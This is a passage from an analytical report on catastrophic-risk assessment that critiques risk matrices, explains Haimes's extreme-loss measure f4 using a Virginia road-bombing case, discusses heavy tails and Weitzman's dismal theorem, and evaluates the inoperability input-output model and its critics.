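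The published example describes phase VII without working through it, so it doesn't show how often a dropped scenario returns. Checking could take considerable work, since four options and 300 dropped scenarios make 1,200 pairs. Small risks also add up. If each of the 300 scenarios has a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year, and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens that year is about 26%. Checking scenarios one at a time also misses combinations, and Haimes and colleagues leave simultaneous failures at one site to future research.

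### What a risk matrix can get wrong

Phase V repeats the matrix with numbers in place of words. The analysts divide "loss of life" into three sizes and label the likelihood columns with probabilities. The lowest band runs from 0 to 0.01 and contains both the car bomb and the rail accident. An event with one chance in a hundred goes in the same column as an event with one chance in a million. If each would kill 100 people, the expected number of deaths is 1 for the likelier event and 0.0001 for the other, a ten-thousandfold difference. The matrix is therefore least informative in the band that contains most catastrophic risks, which are the events the analysts most need it for.

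Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that matrices in general have coarse categories, among other faults. He calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and its categories are a poor guide to spending. Rating an uncertain consequence takes personal judgement, so two users may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

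Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats one of Cox's examples of misordered risks. The example uses an American military standard, another edition of which may have been the source for the Virginia team's matrix. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, but an ounce counts as negligible and ten pounds as marginal or worse, so the first fault is rated medium and the second high. Yet the small spills total 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

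The error depends partly on how the analyst describes the fault. Someone who described the small spill as a leak of 52.5 pounds a week would have rated it higher. The result therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the scenarios, which an HHM leaves open.

Cox also showed that a matrix can be worse than a random guess when severe events are rarer than mild ones. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains his argument with a two-by-two matrix. An event is rated medium if only its frequency or only its severity is high, and low if neither is. Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1, that "high" starts at 0.5, and that frequency = 0.75 − severity. An event with severity 0.35 has frequency 0.4 and a risk of 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14, and is rated low. An event with severity 0.05 has frequency 0.7 and a risk of only 0.035,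 but is rated medium. Every event on this line that is rated medium has a smaller risk than every event rated low, so a manager who used the ratings to compare them would always be wrong.

A matrix that only sorts scenarios into "keep" and "drop" will inevitably misorder some of them. Suppose a filter keeps events with a probability above 0.01 and drops the rest, and one row covers losses from $1 million to $10 million. The filter drops an event with probability 0.009 and a loss of $9 million (an expected loss of $81,000) but keeps one with probability 0.011 and a loss of $2 million (an expected loss of $22,000). Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, goes through Cox's general proof. For every risk in the top category to exceed every risk in the bottom one, no top-category cell can share an edge with a bottom-category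 cell. A matrix therefore needs at least one category in between, which a filter with two outcomes doesn't have.

With two further consistency conditions, Cox's theorem puts the whole lowest band of likelihood in the bottom category, because a probability in that band can be arbitrarily close to zero. The Virginia matrix breaks this rule by keeping unlikely events that kill people. This is right for a study of catastrophes, since a filter that followed the rule would drop every catastrophe in the lowest band. Narrower bands, each covering a factor of ten, would reduce the problem, but only if the experts have grounds for choosing one band over another.

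Both Cox and his critics judge a matrix against probability multiplied by consequence, the formula that Kaplan and Garrick rejected as a definition of risk. A manager who considers one disaster worse than many small losses that add up to the same total could reasonably disagree with some of Cox's rankings. That objection does little to defend the matrix, however, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of a given disaster is worse than a one-in-a-million chance on any sensible measure.

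### Defences, tests and alternatives

Practitioners defend the matrix mainly as an aid to discussion. Talbot (2018) argues that it keeps a risk workshop on track, makes priorities somewhat more consistent, and prompts discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts that it can mislead when its users are inexperienced or biased. He objects that the one table of consequences in Cox's paper has poor definitions and that the paper lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions would reduce disagreement between users, but they would not stop risks near the edges of cells from being ranked in the wrong order, which happens because the matrix divides continuous quantities into boxes.

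Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's worst case in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. The severe infections were much rarer (a rank correlation of −0.81), as his argument requires. Even so, every infection rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection rated low. Calculated risks within the low category varied a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3. The team found misordering only after adding four invented cases that fitted the trend in the data. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

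This is modest support for the matrix. The test covered only twelve infections, none rated above medium, so it shows little about how a matrix ranks the most serious risks. The calculated risks also depended on severity scores that the researchers assigned by judgement. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, for a risk of 0.1, and TT virus a severity of 10 and a frequency of 0.3, for a risk of 3. If they had set HIV's severity a hundred times higher, its risk would have been 10, and it would have ranked above TT virus.

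In practice, matrices often have avoidable flaws. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a review of industry papers which found that most of the papers coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Even so, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance recommends the matrix for deciding which issues to treat first and which to set aside for now, much as RFRM does.

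A list of correctly ranked risks could still lead to poor spending. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that working down a priority list can fail to select the best set of measures when their benefits are correlated. Suppose two bomb detectors each have a 50% chance of saving ten lives but use the same sensor, so they work or fail together. A barrier has an independent 50% chance of saving nine. A manager who can afford two measures and follows the list will buy both detectors and have a 50% chance of saving nobody. With one detector and the barrier, that chance falls to 25%, while the expected number of lives saved falls only from 10 to 9.5.

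*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, keeps the matrix but replaces probability with a measure of how effective the safeguards are. This avoids asking for probabilities that nobody has, although two hazards with equally good safeguards may differ greatly in how often they arise. Krisper would give up matrices and instead have experts estimate a range for each quantity, which analysts would then combine by simulation into a curve of exceedance probabilities. Cox asks only for caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind each rating.

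Ranges would make a better first filter even without the simulation. An expert who couldn't say whether the power facility's chance of being bombed was one in a hundred or one in a million would have to record both figures. The analysts could then drop a scenario only if its risk was small at the top of every range. If the blackout might cost $500 million, a one in a hundred chance gives an expected loss of $5 million, so they would keep that scenario. An accident with no spill, with a one in ten chance and a cost of at most $100,000, has an expected loss of at most $10,000, so they could drop it. The expert still has to choose the upper figure, and the calculation leaves out the blackout if the analysts count only traffic signals.

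## Measuring extreme losses and weighing them against cost

Once filtering has left a few scenarios, somebody has to decide how much to spend on them. Analysts commonly compare risks by expected value, multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. Like Kaplan and Garrick, Haimes considers this a poor guide to disasters. In his 2006 talk, he compared an investment of $1,000 with a probability of 1 in 10 to one of $10 million with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Each contributes $100 to the expected value, but no investor would treat them as equal. The same is true of losses, since most firms can absorb $1,000 every ten years or so, while $10 million might ruin them.

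Haimes (1992), in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value*, argues that managers care about the particular case they face, not the average of all similar cases. If an insurer covers 100,000 firms that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million in a given year, it can expect about one such loss a year. The average of $100 per firm helps the insurer set premiums, but any single firm will lose either $10 million or nothing.

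The problem comes from averaging money, not from averaging as such, so "fallacy" is a strong word for it. Paté-Cornell recommends scoring each outcome with a utility function that reflects the decision-maker's attitude to risk, then choosing the option with the highest expected utility. If harm grows with the square of the loss, for example, the rare $10 million loss contributes 10,000 times as much expected harm as the frequent $1,000 one.

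Expected value can also draw attention to extreme events. Baum and Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, note that interest in global catastrophes commonly follows from an ethics of maximising expected value. A yearly chance of one in a million that eight billion people die amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. Haimes proposes reporting extreme losses separately, so that managers don't have to agree on a utility function first.

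### Separate averages for separate ranges

Asbeck and Haimes published the partitioned multiobjective risk method (PMRM) in 1984. It divides the possible losses at two cut-offs, β₁ and β₂, and averages the losses within each range. If p(x) is the probability density of a loss x, then

f2 = ∫ x p(x) dx ÷ ∫ p(x) dx, with both integrals running from 0 to β₁

f3 = the same ratio, from β₁ to β₂

f4 = the same ratio, from β₂ upward

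f5 = ∫ x p(x) dx, from 0 upward

The label f1 denotes cost. The conditional expected value f4 is the average loss given that the loss exceeds β₂, and f5 is the ordinary expected value. Multiplying f2, f3 and f4 by the probabilities of their ranges and adding the results gives f5. Analysts usually choose the cut-offs by exceedance probability.

The chemical tank from the start of the report has an expected loss of $21,750 a year. In the worst one year in 200, when both pumps are out, the average loss is $4.16 million. In the worst one year in 1,000, when the tank bursts, the average is $20 million. All three figures describe the same plant, so f4 means little unless the analyst also states the cut-off.

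Haimes points out that β₂ is essentially what investors call value-at-risk, and f4 is what they call conditional value-at-risk. Santos and Haimes (2004) applied the method to investment portfolios in *Applying the Partitioned Multiobjective Risk Method (PMRM) to Portfolio Selection*. A highway department has no record of bombings comparable to the data on a share that trades every working day, which yields about 2,500 daily returns in ten years, 250 of them in the worst tenth.

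### Protecting a road from a bomb

In the Virginia road study, Haimes and colleagues compared doing nothing with four responses to a major bombing. Nonstructural programmes consist of emergency training, surveillance and public awareness campaigns. A "smart system" extends the state's traffic monitoring to critical structures. Hardening strengthens the roads and bridges, while a protective wall shields nearby buildings but not the road itself. The team had little data, so it relied on expert estimates of the damage. The table gives damage in millions of dollars and cost on a scale where the most expensive option is 100.

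| Option | Cost | 75% value | Worst case | Average damage (f5) | Extreme damage (f4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 200 | 86 | 180 |
| Nonstructural programmes | 20 | 80 | 200 | 70 | 176 |
| Protective wall | 40 | 90 | 170 | 70 | 154 |
| Smart system | 60 | 45 | 150 | 42 | 129 |
| Hardening | 100 | 40 | 130 | 33 | 112 |

The experts expected three in four bombings to do no more damage than the 75% value. The team set the cut-off for f4 at an exceedance probability of 10%, so f4 covers the worst 10% of bombings.

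Judged by average damage alone, the wall is a waste of money, because the nonstructural programmes achieve the same $70 million average at half the cost. But f4, the average damage in the worst tenth of bombings, is $22 million lower with the wall. In the other nine-tenths, average damage is about $61 million with the wall and about $58 million with the programmes. The wall is slightly worse in most bombings and much better in the worst ones, and these differences cancel out in the overall average.

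### Choosing among the options

An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The wall is not Pareto-optimal when the objectives are cost and average damage, and Haimes and colleagues found that adding the road's loss of function as a third objective did not change this. The wall becomes Pareto-optimal when f4 replaces average damage, because every option with lower extreme damage costs more. Reporting f4 can therefore keep a manager from discarding such an option.

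All five options are Pareto-optimal on cost and f4, so the manager still has to choose. For this, Haimes uses the surrogate worth trade-off method, which he and Warren Hall published in 1974. The analyst first works out how much each further reduction in risk costs. In *Risk Assessment for the Prevention of Groundwater Contamination*, Haimes gives the example of a city whose landfills pollute the aquifer that supplies about half its water. On a graph of cost against pollution, the slope at each Pareto-optimal policy is the price of cleaner water, in dollars per part per billion. The officials then rate how worthwhile it seems to buy cleaner water at that price, for instance from −10 to +10. They prefer the policy they rate zero, because at that price they would neither pay for more safety nor give some up to save money.

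With only a few options, this comparison can go wrong if the officials look at one step at a time. Suppose an official wants f4 to fall by at least $0.8 million for each unit of cost. The smart system meets this standard, since it lowers f4 by $51 million for 60 units. But if she starts from doing nothing and looks only at the next option up, the nonstructural programmes, she sees f4 fall by $4 million for 20 units. Because this falls short of her standard, she might well stop and never consider the smart system.

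The wall is a better choice than doing nothing only for someone who would pay one unit of cost for a $0.65 million reduction in f4. Such a person would also pay for the smart system, which lowers f4 by a further $1.25 million for each extra unit. The wall is therefore the best choice only for a department that can afford 40 units but not 60.

f4 is also hard to calculate for decisions made in sequence, the subject of Haimes's sixth question. Analysts usually solve a decision tree from the last decision backward, averaging over chance events at each step. Frohwein, Haimes and Lambert (2000), in *Risk of Extreme Events in Multiobjective Decision Trees Part 2. Rare Events*, explain that this procedure does not work for f4. Suppose half of all years are quiet, with a 10% chance of a $10 million loss, and half are tense, with a 20% chance of a $100 million loss. The worst tenth of outcomes averages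 $10 million in quiet years and $100 million in tense ones, and the mean of these figures is $55 million. But over all years together, the $100 million loss has a probability of 10% and makes up the entire worst tenth, so the correct f4 is $100 million. Frohwein and colleagues avoid this problem by using an approximation of f4 that splits into two parts, which a decision tree can handle.

### Where the tail figure comes from

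The Virginia team built its damage distributions from five expert estimates per option: the best case, the 25% value, the median, the 75% value and the worst case. It put a quarter of the probability between each pair of neighbouring estimates and spread it evenly. For the nonstructural programmes, the top quarter of the probability lies between 80 and 200. The damage with an exceedance probability of 10% is two-fifths of the way down this range, at 200 − 0.4 × 120 = 152. f4 is the average damage between 152 and 200, which is 176.

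The same steps give a formula for any option:

f4 = 0.8 × worst case + 0.2 × 75% value

This reproduces all five values in the table. The extreme-loss figure therefore depends mostly on the experts' worst case. If they had put the worst case for doing nothing at 400 instead of 200, f4 would have risen from 180 to 340, while the average would have risen only from 86 to 111. A stricter cut-off makes f4 depend even more on the worst case, whose weight rises to 0.98 at an exceedance probability of 1%.

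The case for the wall depends on the same estimate. Its f4 is lower than that of the nonstructural programmes only because the experts put its worst case at 170 instead of 200. If both had a worst case of 200, the wall's f4 would be 178, and the programmes would be better as well as cheaper. The wall has the lower f4 as long as its worst case is below 197.5. This break-even figure is probably more useful to a manager than f4, because an engineer may be able to say whether the damage could reach 197.5 without naming an exact worst case.

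The estimates also assume that a bombing has happened and leave out how likely one is. If the chance is 1% a year, the worst tenth of bombings corresponds to the worst 0.1% of years. An analyst who used the worst 10% of years instead would get an f4 of only 8.6 for the option of doing nothing, because nine-tenths of those years have no bombing.

Leaving out the chance of an attack understates the benefit of options that prevent attacks, as surveillance might. If the nonstructural programmes halved that chance to 0.5% a year, the worst 0.1% of years would be those with the worst fifth of the remaining bombings, and the average damage in them would be 152. The wall prevents no attacks, so its figure would stay at 154. The programmes would then have lower extreme damage than the wall at half its cost.

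### Light and heavy tails

For other hazards, analysts can fit a curve to past records, but those records have the fewest data points at the extreme end. Mitsiopoulos and Haimes (1989), in *Generalized Quantification of Risk Associated with Extreme Events*, note that when data are scarce, f4 varies with the assumed shape of the distribution.

Suppose the records show that losses exceed $100 million one time in ten and $200 million one time in a hundred. An exponential curve and a Pareto curve, in which probability falls as a power of the loss, can both fit these points. Each tenfold drop in probability adds $100 million to the loss on the exponential curve and doubles the loss on the Pareto curve.

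| Exceedance probability | Loss, exponential | f4, exponential | Loss, Pareto | f4, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 143 | 100 | 143 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 243 | 200 | 286 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400 | 443 | 800 | 1,145 |

The exponential and Pareto curves give the same f4, to the nearest million, at the 10% cut-off used in Virginia. At a cut-off of one in 10,000, the Pareto figure is more than twice the exponential one. The chance of a loss above $1 billion is one in ten billion on the exponential curve and about one in 21,000 on the Pareto curve. A few decades of records would not be enough to tell which curve is right.

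Mitsiopoulos and Haimes looked for results about f4 that hold for any distribution. A standard inequality of this kind limits the average of the worst share q of losses to √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations above the mean. For the worst tenth, the limit is three standard deviations, which is informative. For the worst one in 10,000, it is about 100, which is too loose to help with most decisions.

Extreme-value statistics, which studies the largest value in a large sample, describes more precisely how tails differ. For most distributions in common use, the largest value, suitably rescaled, follows one of three patterns. Mitsiopoulos, Haimes and Li (1991), in *Approximating Catastrophic Risk Through Statistics of Extremes*, derived approximations of f4 for all three and checked them on six familiar distributions, including the normal, Pareto and uniform.

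| Type | Example | Average loss beyond a cut-off b |
|---|---|---|
| I | Exponential tail | b + m, where m is a constant |
| II | Pareto tail with exponent a | ab/(a − 1), if a is more than 1 |
| III | Even spread up to a maximum w | (b + w)/2 |

As the cut-off rises, the gap between b and f4 stays the same for the exponential tail, widens for the Pareto tail and shrinks to zero for the tail with a maximum. The Virginia distributions belong to this last type, type III, because the team took the experts' answer for the worst case and assumed that no loss could exceed it.

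The Pareto formula follows from the probability that a loss above b is also above x, which is (b/x)ᵃ. Integrating this probability over all x above b gives the average excess, b/(a − 1), and adding b gives the average loss, ab/(a − 1). For exponents of 3, 1.5 and 1.1, the average is 1.5, 3 and 11 times the cut-off, respectively. For an exponent of 1 or less, the integral diverges and the average is infinite.

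An analyst could easily miss an infinite average, because any list of recorded losses has a finite one. When the true average is infinite, the average of the recorded losses tends to rise as more are added, mostly in jumps when a loss exceeds all earlier ones. *Catastrophic risk* (Geiger, 2024) uses descriptive statistics and simple distributions instead of extreme-value theory and expected utility. This makes the calculation easier, but choosing a simple distribution still means assuming something about losses that nobody has seen.

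### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued that there is a more basic problem than choosing the wrong curve. His "dismal theorem" concerns disasters whose size has no known limit, with climate change as the main example. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asks how much people should give up today to secure one extra unit of consumption for their descendants in about two centuries.

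Let C be consumption at that time, after climate damage, with today's level set at 1. Weitzman starts from a standard assumption in economics, that an extra unit is worth C⁻ᵑ, where η measures how much more it matters to the poor than to the rich. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people with half of today's consumption. The amount worth giving up today is then

d × the average of C⁻ᵑ over all possible futures

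where d is a discount for the delay. If the logarithm of C follows a normal curve with a known spread, this average is finite. But nobody knows the spread, and people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this uncertainty turns the normal curve into a Student-t curve, which has much heavier tails. The average then becomes infinite, and more observations do not cure this as long as their number is finite.

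The average is infinite because of the very poorest futures. With η = 2 and a Student-t curve with ten degrees of freedom, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much in a future with a hundred-billionth of today's consumption as in one with a ten-billionth, but the poorer future is only about three times less likely. It therefore adds more than 30 times as much to the average, and each further tenfold fall in consumption adds more again.

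Weitzman's model differs from a Pareto tail with an exponent below 1, where the losses themselves have no limit. In his model, people can lose no more than all their consumption, but the value placed on that loss is unlimited. His assumption about value is hard to defend when consumption is near zero, since nobody would survive on a ten-billionth of today's consumption.

Weitzman recognises that the calculation needs a limit. He proposes one based on the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death, but he applies the concept to the end of civilisation or of the natural world as we know it. The average is then finite, but it depends heavily on a parameter he describes as "presumably very big". A computer simulation would also have to cover outcomes very far into the tail to be credible.

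William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, disputes how widely the theorem applies in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He grants that Weitzman has an important point about choosing distributions, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which leave out many kinds of uncertainty. In a later paper, he traces the infinite expected loss to heavy tails combined with unlimited exposure, so removing either one avoids it.

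Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in 2011 that it makes little sense to place an unlimited value on extra consumption, and that once there is a limit, a light tail can justify more spending than a heavy one. The two curves fitted to the same records show how this can happen. If every loss above $200 million is counted as $200 million, the average of the worst tenth is $139 million on the exponential curve and $134 million on the Pareto curve. On both curves, a loss above $200 million has a probability of one in a hundred. Those losses are larger on the Pareto curve, but the limit removes that difference. Between $100 million and $200 million, the Pareto curve puts more of the probability near the lower end, so its average is smaller.

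The critics are right that the infinity is a product of the model and no reason to spend everything on one danger. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particulars. His idea that the answer may depend on a limit the data cannot supply still holds. Suppose that disasters above a million deaths follow a Pareto curve, and that the limit is eight billion deaths, roughly everyone alive. With an exponent of 3, the average is 1.5 million deaths, and raising the limit a millionfold, to count future people who would never be born, leaves it almost unchanged. With an exponent of 0.5, the average is about 178 million deaths under the lower limit and 179 billion under the higher one. Analysts can therefore leave open whether to count future generations unless the tail is heavy, in which case their choice largely determines the result.

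## Tracing a failure through connected industries

When a bridge closes, the losses go well beyond the repair bill. Staff arrive late or not at all, deliveries are delayed, shops lose customers, and the firms that supply those shops sell less. Haimes gives the example of two bridge-tunnels at Hampton Roads. About 45,000 people live on one side of the water and work on the other, and his centre estimated that closing both would cost the southeastern side $110 million a year. The centre makes such estimates with the inoperability input-output model (IIM), which uses records of what industries buy from one another to calculate how a loss spreads.

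### Kinds of coupling

The forms of coupling that Haimes and colleagues distinguish fail in different ways. A physical coupling carries matter, energy or signals, as when a refinery sends petrol down a pipeline. If the valves between the refinery's tanks and the pipeline jam shut, no petrol leaves. Engineers usually build such links to be strong and often duplicate them, so failures are rare. But a pipe cannot adapt once broken, so failures can be very damaging.

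Information coupling is the passing of data from one device to another, and logical coupling is the rules one system follows in responding to another's measurements. A pump that starts when a distant gauge reads low is logically coupled to the gauge. An attacker who knows the rule can send false readings without tampering with the pump or the wiring, and operators will struggle to notice false readings that stay within the normal range.

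Economic ties between regions usually dampen a disruption, because customers can turn to suppliers elsewhere. Haimes and colleagues found some evidence of this in government reports after hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. Refineries farther from the damage relied less on oil from the Gulf of Mexico and had better supplies of crude. Between industries, a fall in sales of a finished product reduces demand for its ingredients.

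The basic IIM represents the links between industries. To include a jammed valve or a false reading, an analyst must first express it as a percentage of lost production or sales.

### From Leontief's model to inoperability

The IIM is a rearrangement of a model by Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics for it in 1973. For an economy with n industries, Leontief wrote

x = Ax + c

Here x is the list of the industries' outputs, and c is what final users such as households and governments buy. Each entry aᵢⱼ in the table of coefficients A is the value of industry i's product that industry j needs to make one dollar's worth of its own, so Ax is everything that industries buy from each other. The equation holds if industries and final users use everything produced and each industry's purchases stay in proportion to its output.

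Haimes and a colleague, Jiang, turned this into a model of disruption in 2001. Let x and c be the planned values, and x′ and c′ the values after something has gone wrong. Both pairs satisfy Leontief's equation, so one can subtract the second from the first:

x − x′ = A(x − x′) + (c − c′)

Dividing each row by that industry's planned output turns the left side into inoperability, qᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)/xᵢ, the share of planned production that industry i fails to deliver. The result is

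q = A\*q + c\*

with a\*ᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼxⱼ/xᵢ and c\*ᵢ = (cᵢ − cᵢ′)/xᵢ. The entry a\*ᵢⱼ is the share of industry i's planned output that industry j buys, and c\*ᵢ is the drop in industry i's sales to final users, again as a share of its planned output. Solving for q gives

q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c\* = c\* + A\*c\* + A\*A\*c\* + …

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the original shock, the second is its effect on direct suppliers, the third its effect on their suppliers, and so on.

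For example, suppose a metal works buys 40% of a power company's output, and the power company buys 20% of the metal works' output for its cables. Households then cut their use of electricity by an amount equal to 10% of the power company's production. With the power company as industry 1,

q₁ = 0.4q₂ + 0.1

q₂ = 0.2q₁

The power company loses 10% at first, so it buys less cable and the metal works loses 2%. The metal works then needs less electricity, so the power company loses another 0.8%, and the metal works loses another 0.16% as a result. Each round of losses is 8% as large as the one before, and the totals settle at about 10.9% for the power company and 2.2% for the metal works.

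The equations are linear, so the results are proportional to the households' cut. If households cut twice as much, both results double, to 21.7% and 4.3%. *Application of the inoperability input—output model (IIM) for systemic risk assessment* (Crowther and Haimes, 2005) describes the IIM as estimating "cascading inoperability", but this sort of cascade always dies away, so the two companies don't bring each other down, however large the shock.

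### Recovery over time

The basic model gives one set of losses without saying how long they last. Lian and Haimes added time in the dynamic IIM, which in its usual form is

q(t+1) = q(t) + K[A\*q(t) + c\*(t) − q(t)]

The bracket is the gap between an industry's current inoperability and the level implied by its customers' condition. K is a table with one resilience coefficient, kᵢ, for each industry, which is the fraction of the gap that the industry closes each day. If kᵢ is 0.1 and nothing else is wrong, an industry that starts at 50% inoperability is at 45% after one day and 40.5% after two.

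An analyst can calculate the coefficient, k, from a recovery time. An industry that starts with no production and regains 99% of it in 60 days has a k of about 0.074 and loses about 13 days' worth of output. If it recovers in 30 days, k is about 0.142 and the loss is about 7 days of output. A manager can therefore put a dollar value on faster recovery and compare it with the cost of spare parts or repair crews.

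The dynamic IIM separates resilience from vulnerability, which people often confuse. Moving a hospital's generator out of the basement makes the hospital less vulnerable to floods, which would reduce the initial shock in the model. A contract for the rapid delivery of another generator makes the hospital more resilient, which would raise k.

One coefficient per industry is a crude summary, though, and fits poorly with Haimes's own warning against reducing vulnerability to one score. Recovery speed also depends on what broke. A power company may restring fallen lines within days but wait many months for a large transformer, so the k that analysts calculate from storms could be far too high for an event that destroys transformers. For an unprecedented event, analysts have no recorded recovery to use and must estimate k by judgement.

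### A nuclear explosion above the north-east

Haimes's centre faced this problem when it worked for a national commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks. A nuclear weapon that explodes at high altitude produces an intense electromagnetic pulse, and a few tens of volts can be enough to damage some electronic components. The analysts drew a circle with a radius of 584 miles around a point in eastern Pennsylvania, which included the coast from Maine to South Carolina. They then estimated how much nearly 500 industries would lose from power failures and damage to vulnerable equipment.

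In the study of recovery times, power starts at 100% inoperability and the equipment at 75%, and both are 99% restored after 60 days. Restoring power in 30 days instead would save $12.0 billion, an average of about $400 million for each day cut. Restoring the equipment in 30 days would save $8.1 billion, or about $270 million for each day cut. In a separate calculation of losses over a full year, restoring 2.1% of power operations would save $65 billion, as would restoring 9% of the vulnerable equipment.

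Comparisons like these are useful if the estimated losses are roughly accurate, but another of the study's results suggests they may not be. The study lists the ten industries whose workers would lose the most earnings if power took 60 days to recover. Utility workers would lose the most, $694 million, while health workers would lose $94 million. Workers in all ten industries would lose about $1.5 billion in total. If 40 million people work in the region and earn $100 a day, that is less than half of their combined pay for one day, although the outage is equivalent to about 13 days without any electricity.

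A likely explanation is that the model passes losses from customers to their suppliers, because a\*ᵢⱼ measures how much industry i sells to industry j. When the power industry stops, its suppliers lose orders. The industries with the highest inoperability in Haimes's chart for a power outage include coal and railways, which supply power stations. Hospitals and offices would suffer mainly from having no electricity, but the equations give them small losses because they sell little to power companies.

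### Lost orders and lost supplies

Many disasters reduce what industries can supply, but Leontief's equation has no input for that loss. *Assessing the Macroeconomic Impacts of Disasters* (Vanniya Perumal, Thissen and colleagues, 2025) explains that analysts who use the IIM typically represent lost supply by an equivalent fall in demand. Suppose, for example, that the power company loses a tenth of its generators but keeps its households fully supplied. The metal works then bears the whole cut, losing a quarter of its electricity and perhaps a quarter of its production, but the IIM's figure for the metal works is still 2.2%.

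Substituting demand for supply can also make the estimated losses too large. Suppose a disaster halves the capacity of both companies, and an analyst enters 0.5 for each in c\*. The calculated loss is 76% for the power company and 65% for the metal works, although each can still produce half of its planned output. If the disaster destroys both companies and the analyst enters 1, the calculated losses are 152% and 130% of their production. c\* should contain only lost sales to final users, which make up 60% of the power company's output and 80% of the metal works'. Entering the whole loss of production counts the sales between the two companies twice. Oosterhaven and Többen (2017), in *On the sensitivity of impact estimates for fixed ratios assumptions*, attribute inflated losses in typical IIM studies to this kind of double counting.

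Something similar may have affected one of Haimes's own examples. He estimates that calling up the roughly 230,000 members of the National Guard who have civilian jobs would cost the economy $50 billion a year, or about $217,000 per person called up. His other figures imply a national product of just over $64,000 per worker. Part of the gap exists because the IIM adds up total output, which counts steel once when the mill sells it and again as part of a car. Double counting alone is unlikely to explain why the first figure is more than three times the second.

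The model is more reliable when demand actually falls. In another of Haimes's cases, the government raises its terrorism alert to red for a week, businesses close and people stay at home for some time afterwards. The estimated loss is $6.3 billion for an alert in the Newark area, $50 billion for greater New York and $209 billion for the whole country, compared with about $83 billion for New York City's losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Closed restaurants buy less fish, and the equations describe this kind of link well. The estimates are still probably too high, because people who skip a restaurant meal may spend the money on something else.

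### Haimes's conditions and his critics

Haimes listed the model's limitations himself, with a response to each.

| Limitation | Haimes's response |
|---|---|
| It is static | Use it for slowly changing risks, or use the dynamic version |
| It is linear | Use it for changes that are small compared with the whole economy |
| It leaves out substitution between products | Use it where substitution is unimportant, or work out its effects separately |
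| Detailed data on about 500 industries appear only every five years | Use the yearly data on 60 industries |

The requirement that changes be small is hard to reconcile with the electromagnetic pulse study, in which a large region loses all its power. Even if power companies account for a small part of the economy's sales, sales are a poor measure of how large the change is, because the companies' customers cannot work without power.

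The second and third conditions are also hard to meet together, because other firms can usually supply substitutes when a disruption is small, and a disruption large enough to exhaust those substitutes is no longer small. The model suits small disruptions that other firms cannot make up for, such as the loss of a minor product with only one maker, but most catastrophes are not of that kind.

Economists have been more critical. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, argue that the IIM is a straightforward, though potentially very relevant, application of the standard input-output model. The derivation supports this, since it consists of a subtraction and a division. The IIM can therefore use decades of official data, but it also has every weakness of Leontief's assumptions.

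In *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model* (2017), Oosterhaven argues that the IIM captures only some of the indirect losses from a disaster, tends to overestimate those, and leaves out most of the gains, such as the extra sales a flooded factory's competitors may make. He concludes that governments should not use the IIM to decide which industries to protect first, which is one of the main uses Haimes gives for it. In his 2025 slides, *On Math versus Econ in Input-Output Models*, he still considers the assumption that firms cannot substitute inputs a problem for any supply shock. He accepts the assumption of unlimited supply at the bottom of a business cycle, when firms have idle capacity, but expects overestimates at other times.

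His point about ranking is the most damaging for risk management. The IIM treats an industry with many competitors the same as one with none if their sales are similar, so it can rank industries in the wrong order. If every loss were too high by the same factor, a manager could still use the ranking.

### How much substitution matters

Oosterhaven and Többen measured the effect of the fixed proportions by adding them one at a time to a flexible model. They applied the model to the 2013 floods on the Danube and the Elbe, using estimates of lost capacity based on how many people in each German state worked less than normal. In the flexible version, firms and households can change what they buy and from whom, but stay as close as possible to their old habits. The next version adds the IIM's fixed proportions for industry, and later versions also fix the purchases of households and then of governments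 and investors. The table gives the indirect loss across Germany as a percentage of the direct loss.

| What is fixed | Bavaria | Saxony | Saxony-Anhalt | Thuringia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Industry's proportions, as in the IIM | 13 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Households' purchases as well | 15 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| All purchases | 64 | 125 | 114 | 93 |

The IIM's proportions roughly double the indirect loss, and holding everything fixed multiplies it by at least 12. Oosterhaven and Többen consider that last version very implausible, so the lower rows matter less than the second row. They also cite an earlier comparison for floods in Italy's Po delta, in which another model with fixed proportions gave national losses 1.5 to 7 times those of two more flexible models, depending on the assumed course of recovery.

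These are comparisons between models, and the flexible model is also biased because it allows maximum substitution, which few firms could achieve in the first days after a flood. The real indirect losses probably lie between the figures in the first two rows, although nothing in the exercise confirms this.

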